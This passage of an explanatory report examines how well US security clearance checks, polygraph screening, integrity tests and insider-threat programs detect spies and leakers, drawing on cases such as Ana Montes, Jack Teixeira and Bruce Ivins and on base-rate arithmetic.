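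Earl Pitts, an earlier FBI spy, was caught in a similar way when his former Soviet handler became an informer and named him. By then Pitts had moved into personnel security, the part of the FBI meant to keep spies out.

### Ana Montes

Unlike Ames and Hanssen, Montes was already a spy when she applied to the Defense Intelligence Agency. In March 1985 she flew to Cuba on false passports for training. The Cubans taught her to receive coded radio messages and, according to Herbig, gave her practice polygraphs. She joined the agency that September. At the time, it did not give applicants polygraphs or psychological tests.

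The first background investigation did raise the question of her loyalty. The Department of Defense Inspector General reports that an official connected with her old job suggested she was disloyal because she opposed US policy on Nicaragua. She replied by citing her constitutional rights, an answer that any system that respects free speech would struggle to dismiss, and the agency granted her access.

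Her 1991 reinvestigation came closer to finding a reason to act. Montes told the investigators that she had lied on her application about a past incident, apparently of drug use, and had given a false date for it. Two days later she contacted them again with another admission. Reviewers still had some concern about her honesty, but the lie was six years old and they renewed her access. Like the invented applicant Linh Tran, she got credit for correcting the record herself. The rules have no good way to distinguish ordinary remorse from a minor confession like hers, made while she was hiding her spying.

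The following year she used privacy law to request her own security file, photographed the investigators' reports and gave them to the Cubans. In 1994 she passed a polygraph.

A colleague reported his suspicions of Ana Montes in April 1996, after Cuba shot down two civilian aircraft flown by an exile group. He thought she had behaved oddly during the crisis, and he knew she had arranged a meeting between officials and retired officers just before it. An agency investigator interviewed her that November but could not substantiate the report. Her next reinvestigation, which ended in March 1997, found nothing of concern.

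By 1998 the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent who had apparently travelled to the US naval base at Guantanamo Bay. As with Hanssen, it first thought the person probably worked for the CIA. In 2000 Scott Carmichael, the Defense Intelligence Agency investigator who had interviewed Montes four years earlier, heard about the search and checked his own agency's travel records. He found her name and remembered her. So the colleague's report helped, but only after information from elsewhere had narrowed the search.

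When FBI agents confronted Montes, they told her that a senior Cuban intelligence official had provided information implicating her. They arrested her on 21 September 2001, sooner than they wanted, because she was about to join a team supporting the bombing of Afghanistan.

The three cases match what Herbig found in the wider group. Surveillance and tips make up about 60 per cent of the known methods of detection, although the government often conceals how it caught someone. Suspicious polygraph results appear only in a miscellaneous category, and routine reinvestigation is not listed.

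### Why nobody can calculate a success rate

We can't fully judge clearance checks because we don't know how many bad applicants they stopped and have only an incomplete count of those they let through.

When an agency refuses a man clearance because of his gambling debts, its records can't show whether he would have spied, as Aldrich Ames did, or been an honest employee with a bad habit.

Undetected spies are also missing from the data. Wood and Wiskoff warned in the first PERSEREC study, *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (1992), that it was impossible to know how many people had spied without being caught, or had been caught but not prosecuted. The number of public cases also depends on prosecution policy. It rose sharply in the 1980s partly because the government had decided in the late 1970s to take more spies to court.

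The figures can also make recent spying careers look too short, because they include only spies who have been caught. Herbig finds it heartening that the share of spies who lasted five years or more fell from 37 per cent in the earliest group to 18 per cent in the latest. Detection may have improved, but a careful spy who began in 2005 could still be working. Marta Velazquez, who recruited Montes, began working for Cuba in 1983, and the public did not learn of it until 2013.

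The questionnaire or the polygraph presumably deters some would-be spies from applying. This may be one of the most valuable things vetting does, but it leaves no trace.

Even the spies who were caught are hard to learn from without a comparison group. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80 per cent of their 150 cases showed at least one problem that the adjudicative guidelines cover, such as debt, drug use or foreign ties. But they did not know how many loyal clearance holders have the same problems, and they concluded that these factors cannot predict espionage by themselves.

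### The defence of vetting

Defenders of clearance checks can point out that known spies are very rare. Herbig and Wiskoff counted 35 Americans known to have been spying or trying to spy in 1985, the worst year on record, when 4.3 million people held defence clearances. That is about one known spy for every 120,000 clearance holders, and some of the 35 had no clearance. Defenders would say that a working screen produces numbers like these, and that it should be judged by how well it keeps spies out, not by how many it catches.

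This argument is reasonable, and the Boone case gives it some support. Herbig and Wiskoff say that clearance procedures are not designed to identify spies, which is the job of counterintelligence. But the figures would look the same if hardly anyone wanted to spy. The number of known spies is the product of four things: the number of applicants, the share who would spy if cleared, the share of those would-be spies whom the checks miss, and the share of the missed spies who are later caught. Only the first is known with any confidence.

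The invented figures below show the problem for a million applicants.

| | Would spy if cleared | Stopped by the checks | Cleared | Later caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective checks | 1,000 | 980 | 20 | 10 |
| Useless checks, few spies | 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Useless checks, poor detection | 200 | 0 | 200 | 10 |

An agency would know of ten spies in every case. If it abolished the checks, it would let in 980 more spies in the first case and none in the others. In the third case, 190 spies would still be at work.

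Differences between adjudicators could help to tell these situations apart. Because the guidelines have no fixed cut-offs, some adjudicators are probably more lenient than others. If cases reach them more or less at random, researchers could follow the people whom lenient adjudicators cleared and strict ones would have refused. Espionage is too rare to measure this way, so the researchers would have to count security violations or dismissals instead. They would learn more about whether the guidelines predict carelessness than about whether they predict betrayal.

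Agencies could also send test applicants with false histories and count how many pass. This would measure how well investigators detect invented stories, but a test applicant has less to hide and less to lose than Montes did.

Foreign intelligence archives would be better evidence because they do not depend on American investigators having caught anyone. A foreign service knows which of its recruits applied for sensitive jobs and which were turned away by the checks. If its files showed many refusals, that would be good evidence that the checks stop recruited spies, though the files would provide little evidence about people who volunteer to spy years after they are hired. The US government could start with its own records, which Herbig and Wiskoff say contain more espionage cases than public records do.

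## Can a polygraph or a psychological test reveal hidden intent?

Background checks collect evidence about what someone has done. Some US agencies also use polygraphs, which record bodily reactions during questioning, to look for signs that a person is hiding something, and many private employers give applicants written honesty tests. Neither method detects intent. A polygraph gives modest evidence about whether someone is lying about a particular act, and a written test gives weak evidence about which applicants will steal stock or miss shifts.

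### What a polygraph records

A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance, which changes with sweating, while a person answers yes-or-no questions. The examiner infers from the pattern of reactions whether the answers were truthful. The main scientific assessment of this inference is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which the Department of Energy commissioned during a dispute about testing staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories.

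In the comparison question test, a common polygraph format, the examiner asks about the matter under investigation, such as a missing file. They also ask questions that would make almost anyone uneasy, such as whether the person has ever stolen something small from work. In theory, an honest person worries more about the small theft and a guilty person worries more about the file, so a stronger reaction to the file question suggests a lie.

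But an innocent person who knows that the file question could end their career may react to it just as strongly. The council found that fear of being disbelieved, or anxiety about the test, can produce the same responses as deception. Some evidence suggests that truthful people are especially likely to look deceptive if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already think they are guilty. No bodily response is specific to lying. Researchers who look for signs of deception in an AI model's internal activity also have to ask what else could produce those signs.

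The examiner affects the result too. Before the test, examiners discuss the questions and may try to convince the person that the instrument will expose any lie, sometimes with a deceptive demonstration, according to *Lie Detection and the Polygraph*, the opening chapter of the National Academies' review. An examiner who expects guilt may also run the test or read the chart differently.

Another format, the concealed information test, is designed to detect recognition instead of fear. An examiner might ask a burglary suspect whether the burglar came in by the front door, the kitchen door, the bathroom window or the balcony. If a suspect who denies all knowledge keeps reacting most to the correct answers, they probably know more than they admit. The examiner has to know the details of the crime already, so this test can't show whether an employee has committed an unknown act of espionage.

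### Known events and open-ended questions

The council found 57 studies good enough to use in estimating accuracy. All of them concerned specific incidents, usually crimes staged for the research. It scored them on an index that is roughly the chance that a random liar will look more deceptive than a random truth-teller, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.86 in the laboratory studies and 0.89 in the seven field studies, which used real police cases. In studies where the test wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of truthful people, the share of liars it caught ranged from 43 to 100 per cent.

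The council concluded that polygraphs distinguish lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection" when examiners ask about a known event and the people tested have no training in beating the test. It thought the published accuracy figures were too high even for that use. Volunteers in a mock crime have little to lose. In field studies, researchers often rely on confessions to establish who was guilty, but suspects who fail a polygraph face more pressure to confess. Liars who pass may never confess, so researchers tend to miss the test's worst mistakes.

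Screening staff or applicants is harder because the examiner has no specific event to ask about. The questions have to be general, such as whether the person has ever revealed classified information to someone unauthorised. A loyal officer may react because they remember a careless remark to a spouse, while a colleague who made the same remark may have forgotten it and not react. The council found only one field study that was directly relevant to the accuracy of pre-employment screening, and it was flawed.

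The American Polygraph Association, the main professional body, thinks this is too pessimistic. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* reports that the association cites 80 research projects since 1980 with accuracy of 80 to 98 per cent. The association concedes that most of them studied specific events, and it blames poor funding for the lack of screening research. It argues that accuracy should not fall much in screening, because the instrument records the same bodily measures in both settings. But the questions are much vaguer in screening, which makes it harder to tell an honest reaction from a guilty one.

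Screening applicants also requires a prediction. If an examiner concludes that an applicant is lying about past drug use, the agency still has to decide whether the lie means the applicant is likely to become a spy. The council found no explicit theory, let alone evidence, linking such lies to future spying. A flawless lie detector would probably have passed Aldrich Ames when he joined the CIA, because he started spying only much later.

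People can also learn to alter the reactions that a polygraph records. The council thought such countermeasures could lower accuracy, particularly with serious spies who have the motive and resources to use them well. It asked federal agencies for classified research on countermeasures but received none. The Cubans trained Ana Montes with practice tests, and she passed her polygraph.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

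To show what these limits mean for screening, the council imagined testing 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than it expected from real polygraphs. Examiners still have to choose how strong a reaction counts as failure. With a sensitive setting, they fail people for fairly weak reactions, and with a strict setting, only for strong ones.

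| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Everyone who fails | 1,606 | 41 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

On the strict setting, the examiners judge more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly, but they could judge 99.9 per cent correctly by passing everyone without a test.

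The chance that someone who fails is a spy depends on three numbers. Sensitivity is the share of spies who fail, which is 8 out of 10, or 80 per cent, on the sensitive setting. The false-positive rate is the share of loyal employees who fail, which is 1,598 out of 9,990, or about 16 per cent. The base rate is 0.1 per cent. The formula is:

chance of being a spy = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

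With these numbers, the chance that someone who fails is a spy is 0.0008 ÷ (0.0008 + 0.1598), or about 0.5 per cent, so about 199 of every 200 people who fail are loyal. On the strict setting, sensitivity falls to 20 per cent and the false-positive rate to 0.39 per cent, and the chance rises to about 4.9 per cent. Of the 41 people who then fail, 39 are loyal, and eight of the ten spies pass.

The base rate matters so much because failing the test multiplies the starting odds that someone is a spy. On the sensitive setting, 80 per cent of spies fail and 16 per cent of loyal employees do, so a failure multiplies the odds by five. The odds start at 1 to 999 and rise only to 5 to 999. If spies were ten times as common, the odds before and after a failure would both be about ten times as high.

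| Spies per 10,000 people tested | Chance that a person who fails is a spy: sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 4.8% | 34% |
| 5,000 | 83% | 98% |

The last row is like a criminal investigation in which half the suspects are guilty, and a failed test there is strong evidence. The top row is probably closest to security screening. In 1985 there was about one known spy for every 120,000 clearance holders, and even if the true number of spies were ten times higher, there would be fewer than one per 10,000.

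A pass is also weaker evidence than it looks. On the strict setting, about 1 in 1,245 of those who pass is a spy, only slightly better than the 1 in 1,000 before testing. Yet the National Research Council found a widespread belief among polygraph and counterintelligence officials that someone who passes is "cleared". The agencies seemed to be using forgiving settings. Of 8,784 counterintelligence tests that the Defense Department reported in 2001, 290, or 3 per cent, produced significant reactions or substantive information. The council estimated that Robert Hanssen, whom the FBI never tested, would probably have passed three tests over 15 years of spying under the protocol the bureau later adopted.

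Doctors also screen healthy people with imperfect tests, but they can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test. A security officer has no better test, so finding the eight spies means investigating all 1,606 people who failed. Agencies that cannot finish these investigations may leave innocent people's cases open. A commission led by William Webster, a former FBI director, reported that the CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which in effect suspended the officers involved, sometimes for years.

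### Why agencies still screen people

Despite this arithmetic, supporters of screening make a good case that a polygraph can be useful without being accurate. People sometimes confess during the examination to things that no records check would have found. The prospect of a test may also deter would-be spies from applying, or current staff from selling documents.

The council accepted that screening probably has some value of this kind, but it found many anecdotes and little scientific evidence to support this. It had no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with an inert machine they believe is one. Agencies disagreed about whether the test was meant to detect serious violations or to obtain admissions of any kind, and they did not collect the data needed to measure its accuracy.

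Deterrence also depends on people believing in the machine. A nervous applicant with a drug habit may believe in it, but a spy whose handlers have provided practice tests has much less reason to. So the deterrent is probably weakest against the most dangerous people. An agency also has to weigh it against the loss of skilled staff who leave or never apply because they fear a false accusation, and the risk that officials relax other precautions once everyone has passed. The council concluded that the polygraph's accuracy was "insufficient to justify reliance on its use in employee security screening". It said that if agencies used the test anyway, a failure should lead only to further investigation and never decide someone's career.

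The Department of Energy largely took this advice. In October 2006 it stopped routinely screening employees when there was no specific cause to test them, though it kept some random tests. According to the Congressional Research Service, the number of employees subject to testing fell from an earlier estimate of more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500. The intelligence agencies continued to use polygraphs for screening.

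### The hunt for leakers in 2025 and 2026

Since early 2025, the Trump administration has also used polygraphs widely to find officials who talk to journalists. In February 2025 Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, ordered examiners to ask about unauthorised contact with the media and nonprofit groups in every polygraph the department gave, according to Bloomberg Government's *Noem Directs Polygraph Use to Target Homeland Security Leaks* (2025). By April, dozens of staff at FEMA, the federal disaster agency, had taken tests, Stars and Stripes (2025) reported. That month the FBI's director, Kash Patel, ordered leak tests at the bureau, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2025).

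Some FBI examiners asked agents about more than leaks, including whether they had spoken negatively about Patel, according to Neavling's *FBI Under Patel Uses Polygraphs to Root Out Critics*, which recounts New York Times reporting. An agent can criticize Patel without revealing a secret or breaking a law, so the question tests personal loyalty to the director. Patel also waived polygraph screening for his own deputy and two other senior staff, according to ProPublica's *FBI Director Kash Patel Waived Polygraph Security Screening for Dan Bongino*. In May 2026 he ordered tests for more than two dozen members of his security detail and other staff, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2026).

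By October 2025, Pentagon officials were planning random polygraphs for headquarters staff, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon plans widespread random polygraphs, NDAs to stanch leaks* (2025). In August 2026, investigators tested about 50 members of the Joint Staff after journalists reported that the Iran war had created a munitions shortage, according to TheWrap's *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (2026). The Pentagon's spokesman declined to discuss personnel matters but said protecting classified information was critical to the safety of US troops.

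The polygraph is better suited to a leak inquiry than to screening, because examiners can ask about a known disclosure and few people could have made it. But the base rate is still low. If one of 50 people leaked, about eight innocent people would fail at the council's sensitive setting, and each person who failed would have only about a 9 per cent chance of being the leaker.

*Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (CBS News, 2026) cites two sources who said nobody failed the questions about leaking. With several dozen people tested, that would be very unlikely on the sensitive setting. The examiners may have used something closer to the strict setting, on which a real leaker would pass four times out of five, or they may have resolved suspicious reactions by further questioning. The leaker could also have been someone they never tested. Brian O'Neill,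 drawing on 27 years at the CIA, calls such tests "more theater than fact" in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* (2026).

Politicians on both sides can read too much into a result. In December 2025, three House Democrats wrote that the acting head of the cybersecurity agency CISA had failed a polygraph and persistently requested secrets he did not need, and that together these raised serious questions about his fitness to lead the agency (Thompson, Himes and Swalwell, 2025). They also demanded that the records of six career employees suspended over the incident be cleared. The complaint about the requests may be fair, but by the council's standard the failed test justified only a closer look.

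In November 2026, the attorney general's chief of staff, Jordan Fox, told political appointees at the Justice Department that one of them was a leaker. According to *Trump DOJ's Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists* (McHardy, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, Fox gave them 48 hours to confess and said that those who did not might face polygraphs. The threat alone could produce a confession if the leaker believes it.

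### Written tests of honesty

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 sharply limited private employers' use of polygraphs, largely because of doubts about screening, but it exempted government agencies. Many companies use written integrity tests instead.

There are two main types of integrity test. Overt tests ask directly about dishonesty, for example whether the applicant has ever taken money from an employer, how common they think staff theft is, and how severely a company should punish it. Personality-based tests ask less obvious questions about things such as self-control, dependability, thrill-seeking and attitudes to authority. Psychologists who evaluate applicants for some sensitive government jobs also use personality questionnaires, but mainly to look for disorders that could impair judgement, as psychiatric checks on pilots do.

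Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1993), in *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, pooled 665 results covering 576,460 data points. They estimated a correlation of 0.41 between test scores and supervisors' later ratings of job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, which is strong for a cheap questionnaire. The tests predicted a broad category of disruptive behaviour, including absence and disciplinary problems, better than they predicted theft alone.

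Much of that evidence came from the companies that sell the tests. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, applied stricter standards and kept 104 studies. They estimated a correlation of only 0.15 between test scores and job performance, with 0.27 in studies by test publishers and 0.12 in studies by other researchers. Ones and colleagues defended their higher estimates in a published reply.

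For misconduct at work, the later review found a stronger correlation of 0.32, but it was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct and only 0.15 when researchers used company records. People who admit past theft on a test are probably also more willing to admit later theft in a survey, so the higher figure may partly measure candour. Company records miss thefts that nobody noticed, so the lower figure is probably too low.

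Even the higher estimates would not make integrity tests useful for finding spies. Researchers can compare scores with later petty theft and absence because both are common, but a company or agency may have one traitor in a generation, or none that it knows of. The council's arithmetic also applies to any test, so a questionnaire as accurate as its hypothetical polygraph would still flag about 200 loyal people for each spy it found.

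Spying also differs from pilfering or skipping work. People who do those things are often careless or impulsive, and a test can pick up those habits because they appear in many parts of life. Montes, a model employee, could have answered most questions about theft and reliability honestly and scored well. A spy willing to lie on the test could give the answers an employer wants, which are not hard to guess.

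## What do insider-threat programs watch for after access is granted?

Insider-threat programs monitor employees during their ordinary work, while clearance checks, polygraphs and written tests examine them on occasions they can prepare for. Analysts look at what employees open, copy and print, at changes in their behavior, and at troubles such as debt, drinking or an argument with a manager. These programs draw on what the employer can observe, whereas continuous vetting mainly searches outside records. Before most of the betrayals that researchers have studied, colleagues or supervisors noticed something odd but often did not pass it on.

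### Why agencies began to monitor their own staff

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of classified documents and gave them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret material. Manning had a valid clearance. After the September 2001 attacks, US agencies had widened access to their networks so that analysts could combine what each agency knew. As a result, a junior soldier could read diplomatic cables from around the world.

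A government committee reviewed the government's safeguards. President Obama adopted its proposals on 7 October 2011 in Executive Order 13587, as the White House explained that day. He told agencies to keep sharing information, and ordered every agency that uses classified networks to run a program to detect and prevent insider threats. A new task force, led by the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, had a year to write binding minimum standards.

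Obama issued those standards in November 2012, with a policy that gave agencies 180 days to set up a program (both texts are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents*, 2011). About seven months later, newspapers began publishing secrets that Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, had copied. In 2018, when the task force offered agencies a more advanced framework, many had still not fully met the minimum standards.

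Under the policy, an insider can be a threat "wittingly or unwittingly", so the programs look for careless staff as well as spies. They also look for people who may become violent.

### From a signal to a decision

Each program has a central team, and other offices must let it see their files. Security staff supply polygraph reports, building entry records, and reports of foreign travel and contacts. Human resources supplies payroll records, disciplinary records, and employees' requests to do outside work. Computer staff supply audit data and printing logs.

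Agencies must also be able to monitor what people do on every classified network. Software flags unusual activity, and an analyst must work out what it means. Employees know about this monitoring in general terms, because they sign an agreement that the agency may monitor them on any of its networks, classified or not, and use what it finds against them.

The team also depends on reports from colleagues. Staff with clearances get training within 30 days of starting, and every year after that, on how foreign services recruit people, which behaviour should worry them and how to report it.

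Analysts combine these sources because most signals mean little alone. Suppose Linh Tran, the invented engineer with the credit card debt, now has her clearance and prints 400 pages in a week, ten times her usual number. If an analyst sees that she has a project review on Friday, the analyst closes the matter. But if she has no deadline, the pages concern a project she does not work on, and a colleague has reported that she is furious about a missed promotion, the analyst has good reason to ask more questions. She may still be innocent, perhaps because she is applying for a transfer to the other project and wants to read up on it.

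The insider-threat team must document each matter and its response. If a threat seems possible, the team refers the case to counterintelligence, security, the agency's inspector general or the police. The agency must tell the FBI if secrets may have reached a foreign power. The standards also allow administrative responses, which can be as mild as a conversation with a manager or an offer of counselling. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2017) describes the aim as stopping insiders before they reach a critical point.

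### The critical path

Many teams that hope to intervene early use the critical-path model, which describes how people come to betray an employer. The psychologist Eric Shaw developed it with several colleagues. Shaw and Sellers (2015), in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, describe four elements that tend to build up in roughly the order below. The table gives a figure they cite for each, and what they found in Manning's history.

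| Element | Figure from past cases | Manning |
|---|---|---|
| Predispositions, such as illness that affects judgement, rule-breaking or risky contacts | 30% of people who attacked critical infrastructure computer systems had serious earlier violations | Psychological problems, links to hackers |
| Stressors in work, money or private life | 92% of insiders in a 2010 study had a bad experience at work before giving secrets to a foreign government | Family break-up, bullying, lost jobs |
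| Concerning behaviours | 80% of offenders in a study of computer misuse had already come to their employer's attention | Posted a video of a secure facility on YouTube, reacted violently to performance counselling |
| Poor responses by the organisation | Dismissed employees committed over 80% of sabotage against infrastructure computer systems | The Army deployed her against psychological advice |

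After demoting Manning and planning her discharge, the Army took away her weapon but left her access to classified networks.

Shaw and Sellers do not think the path inevitably leads to harm. Few people with the predispositions ever cause any, and a manager's response can steer someone away or make things worse. One company dismissed its chief information officer for spying on executives' messages, and several years later he hacked its systems. He said security staff had humiliated him when they removed him.

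The figures are weaker evidence than they look because most of them, like Herbig and Wiskoff's, lack a comparison group of loyal employees. A bad experience at work can mean a poor review, a stressful office or a quarrel with a colleague, and most loyal employees have had at least one of those. Hindsight also makes ordinary events look suspicious once someone is known to be a spy. For example, Shaw and Sellers mention Ana Montes's childhood summers with her family in Puerto Rico, which is part of the United States, as travel that may have influenced her allegiance.

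A list of predispositions can also reflect the prejudices of its time. Shaw and Sellers include gender identity disorder among Manning's psychological problems, although American psychiatrists had replaced that diagnosis in 2013, partly because they did not regard being transgender as an illness. US agencies once dismissed gay staff on similar reasoning.

Researchers also disagree about what drives people along the path. Sims (2015), in *Unauthorized Disclosure*, found disgruntlement in 10 of 11 well-known cases of spying and leaking. But Sims counted ideology, disillusionment and divided loyalty as disgruntlement, and almost anyone who betrays an employer has at least one of those motives. Grievance was the strongest motive for only 13 per cent of the people in Herbig's larger collection. Whitty, Ruddy and colleagues (2024), in *The prince of insiders*, describe multiple pathways to stealing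 company secrets.

The model's developers accept some of these limits. Shaw and Sellers wrote that the science of judging security risks "remains in its infancy" and that nobody had firmly established its power to predict who will do harm. Shaw, whose firm sells training in the model, reports in *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* that more than 2,000 practitioners have taken it. Analysts can now score a person in about 20 minutes. Shaw calls the recent additions to the model "useful hypotheses" and warns managers not to assume that an employee in therapy is no longer a risk.

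The model is most convincing about how organisations respond. A manager planning a dismissal can end the person's access first and treat them decently without predicting who will turn hostile.

### Stricter rules for nuclear weapons

People who work with nuclear weapons face closer checks than most clearance holders. The Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program covers those who guard, maintain or control the weapons. A commander or other certifying official approves each person after a records review, a medical evaluation and an interview. From then on, supervisors, colleagues and medical staff must report anything that could affect the person's reliability, such as a new prescription or a failing marriage. The official can take the person off nuclear duty immediately while someone looks into the report.

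The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program covers people with access to certain nuclear materials, weapons and facilities at its laboratories and plants. They need the department's highest clearance and must qualify again every year. Recertification includes a supervisor's review, a medical assessment with a psychological evaluation, and a security review. Staff also take random drug and alcohol tests. A supervisor who has a serious safety or security concern about someone must remove that person immediately.

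Both rely more on regular contact with people who know the employee than an ordinary insider-threat program does. A doctor or supervisor who sees someone often may notice a decline that no database would show. Such checks also cost much more, which is one reason to reserve them for the most dangerous jobs.

Nuclear sites add a protection that works even when all of these judgements are wrong. Under a two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a weapon or certain critical components. At least two authorised people must be present, each able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised act by the other. Airlines later tried a simpler version in the cockpit.

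A two-person rule protects well against a lone insider. If one employee in a thousand would steal nuclear material, two chosen at random would both be willing about once in a million pairings. But real conspirators choose each other, and outsiders can threaten both people at once. In 2004, thieves in Northern Ireland kidnapped the families of two bank managers whose cooperation they needed to open a vault, and escaped with £26 million. Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), written for managers of nuclear sites, reports that groups of insiders carried out about 10 per cent of the crimes in one database.

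### Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira, a junior computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secret intelligence on Discord, an online chat service, in 2022 and 2023. He pleaded guilty in 2024 and received a 15-year prison sentence. Investigators examined what his unit had known in the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023). They found that people around him had noticed four incidents:

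- In July or August 2022, someone saw him reading intelligence reports on Top Secret websites and told his supervisor, who did not record it in writing.
- On 15 September, a member of the unit saw him copying information onto a sticky note. He was told to shred it, but nobody checked what it said or whether he did.
- On 25 October, he asked unusually detailed questions at a briefing and tried to answer others with what seemed to be secret information. His superiors ordered him to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence.
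- On 30 January 2023, a colleague saw him reading intelligence reports again.

The unit wrote memos about the last three incidents. After the fourth, it gave security officials a heavily toned-down account and withheld the memos. The inspector general concluded that three people had intentionally failed to report the details, though they knew it was their duty. Members of the unit had feared that security officials might "overreact". The FBI arrested him in April.

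The Air Force already had a central team to combine such reports. Seeing the problem did not require a psychological model, because Teixeira repeatedly did what his superiors had told him not to do. The inspector general estimated that proper reporting could have shortened the leaks by several months. It could not have prevented them all, because the FBI believes he began posting in February 2022, months before anyone noticed the first incident. But he apparently did not post photographs of documents until about January 2023, so a full report in September 2022 might have stopped him before then.

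Vetters had also found some negative information about Teixeira, but cleared him under the whole-person concept. They did not pass their concerns on to his unit, and the inspector general thought his superiors might have acted faster if they had known. There is a good case for sharing such information, though doing so would also cast suspicion on many loyal people whom adjudicators had decided to trust.

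The unit had made spying on its own networks easy. Teixeira's job was to keep the computers running, and he did not need to read the intelligence on them to do it. Yet the unit encouraged computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand the mission, and many people assumed that anyone with a clearance could read anything on the network. Night-shift staff could be alone for hours, and nobody controlled what they printed. A rule limiting which files computer staff could open would have protected the documents even if every colleague had kept quiet.

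The Air National Guard disciplined or took other action against 15 people, CBS News reported when the findings came out.

### Why organisations discount the signs

Intelligence agencies and elite military units encourage loyalty within the group because it is useful. Bunn and Sagan argue that this makes leaders of these organizations likely to believe that insider threats happen elsewhere. They call this belief "not in my organization". Managers also tend to assume that people they like are trustworthy, which psychologists call the halo effect, and that anyone who has passed a background check is safe.

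After the Indian army attacked Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar in June 1984, officials suggested moving Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards to the outer edge of her compound. Gandhi refused, because removing people of one religion from her house would have undermined her claim to be secular. In October two Sikh guards killed her, one of them her personal favourite. Her reason was still decent. Most Sikh guards were presumably loyal, and treating them all as suspects would have repeated the mistake agencies made when they barred gay employees.

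Colleagues may also recognise a warning sign but have no incentive to report it. Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, had defended suicide bombers to colleagues for years before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. Starting proceedings against him would have taken a lot of work, psychiatrists were in short supply, and he was about to move to another base. Some officers also worried that disciplining a Muslim for his opinions would look discriminatory. Every formal evaluation he received was positive. When an FBI-led task force noticed he was emailing a known extremist, an official checked those evaluations and decided the emails were research.

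Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97 per cent of the insiders had worried a supervisor or colleague before the attack. They suggest that managers test how well their staff report problems and reward those who do. But they chose their cases because each ended badly, so their evidence cannot show how often managers were right to ignore similar signs.

### Bruce Ivins

In September and October 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to journalists and members of Congress. The letters infected 22 people and killed five, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Amerithrax Case*. The Justice Department concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked at the Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland since 1980. Ivins killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so he was never tried, and some of his former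 colleagues disputed the government's conclusion.

A federal judge then authorised a panel, mostly of psychiatrists, to study his medical records and draw lessons. In 2011 the panel called the case against him persuasive, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011). It found that he had a long history of diagnosable mental illness when he joined the laboratory. CBS News (2011) reported that this history would have disqualified him from a Secret clearance, and so from access to anthrax, if officials had known about it.

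Ivins had not disclosed his illness on medical forms, and officials had not followed up. The panel recommended that applicants be required to release their medical records to get a clearance, and that investigators learn to recognise signs of mental illness, according to The Washington Times (2011). An annual psychological evaluation like the Energy Department's might have caught some of this. It might also have failed, since Ivins had, according to one panel member, an impressive capacity to "wall off" parts of his life.

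The panel's members read Ivins's file knowing that he was the alleged sender of the letters, and a great many people with serious psychiatric histories never hurt anyone. Panel members rejected the idea that a bioterrorist has a recognisable profile, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012). However, Ivins's record did contain much more specific warnings than a diagnosis. The panel concluded that only his involuntary commitment to psychiatric care in 2008, long after the letters, had prevented a mass shooting (Reynolds, 2011, *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review*).

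Reynolds also notes that Ivins acknowledged he was the sole custodian of the flask the government identified as the source of the anthrax. If the government was right about him, a two-person rule for that flask might have stopped the attacks even if nobody had known about his illness.

### False alarms, privacy and morale

The public can't easily learn how often insider-threat programs suspect innocent people. The 2012 standards require each program to report annually to the head of its agency on its achievements, resources, risks, goals and main difficulties, but do not require it to report how many employees it investigated and cleared.

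Insider-threat programs probably raise many false alarms, because hostile insiders are about as rare here as in polygraph screening, while debt, anger and late nights at the office are common. After the Fort Hood shooting, a panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined whether anyone could predict such attacks. It warned that checklists of warning signs can produce many false positives when untrained people use them, along with stigma, distrust and reluctance to report, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Violent Behavior Cannot Be Reliably Predicted, Panel Says*. The panel advised the Pentagon to focus on preventing attacks instead of predicting them.

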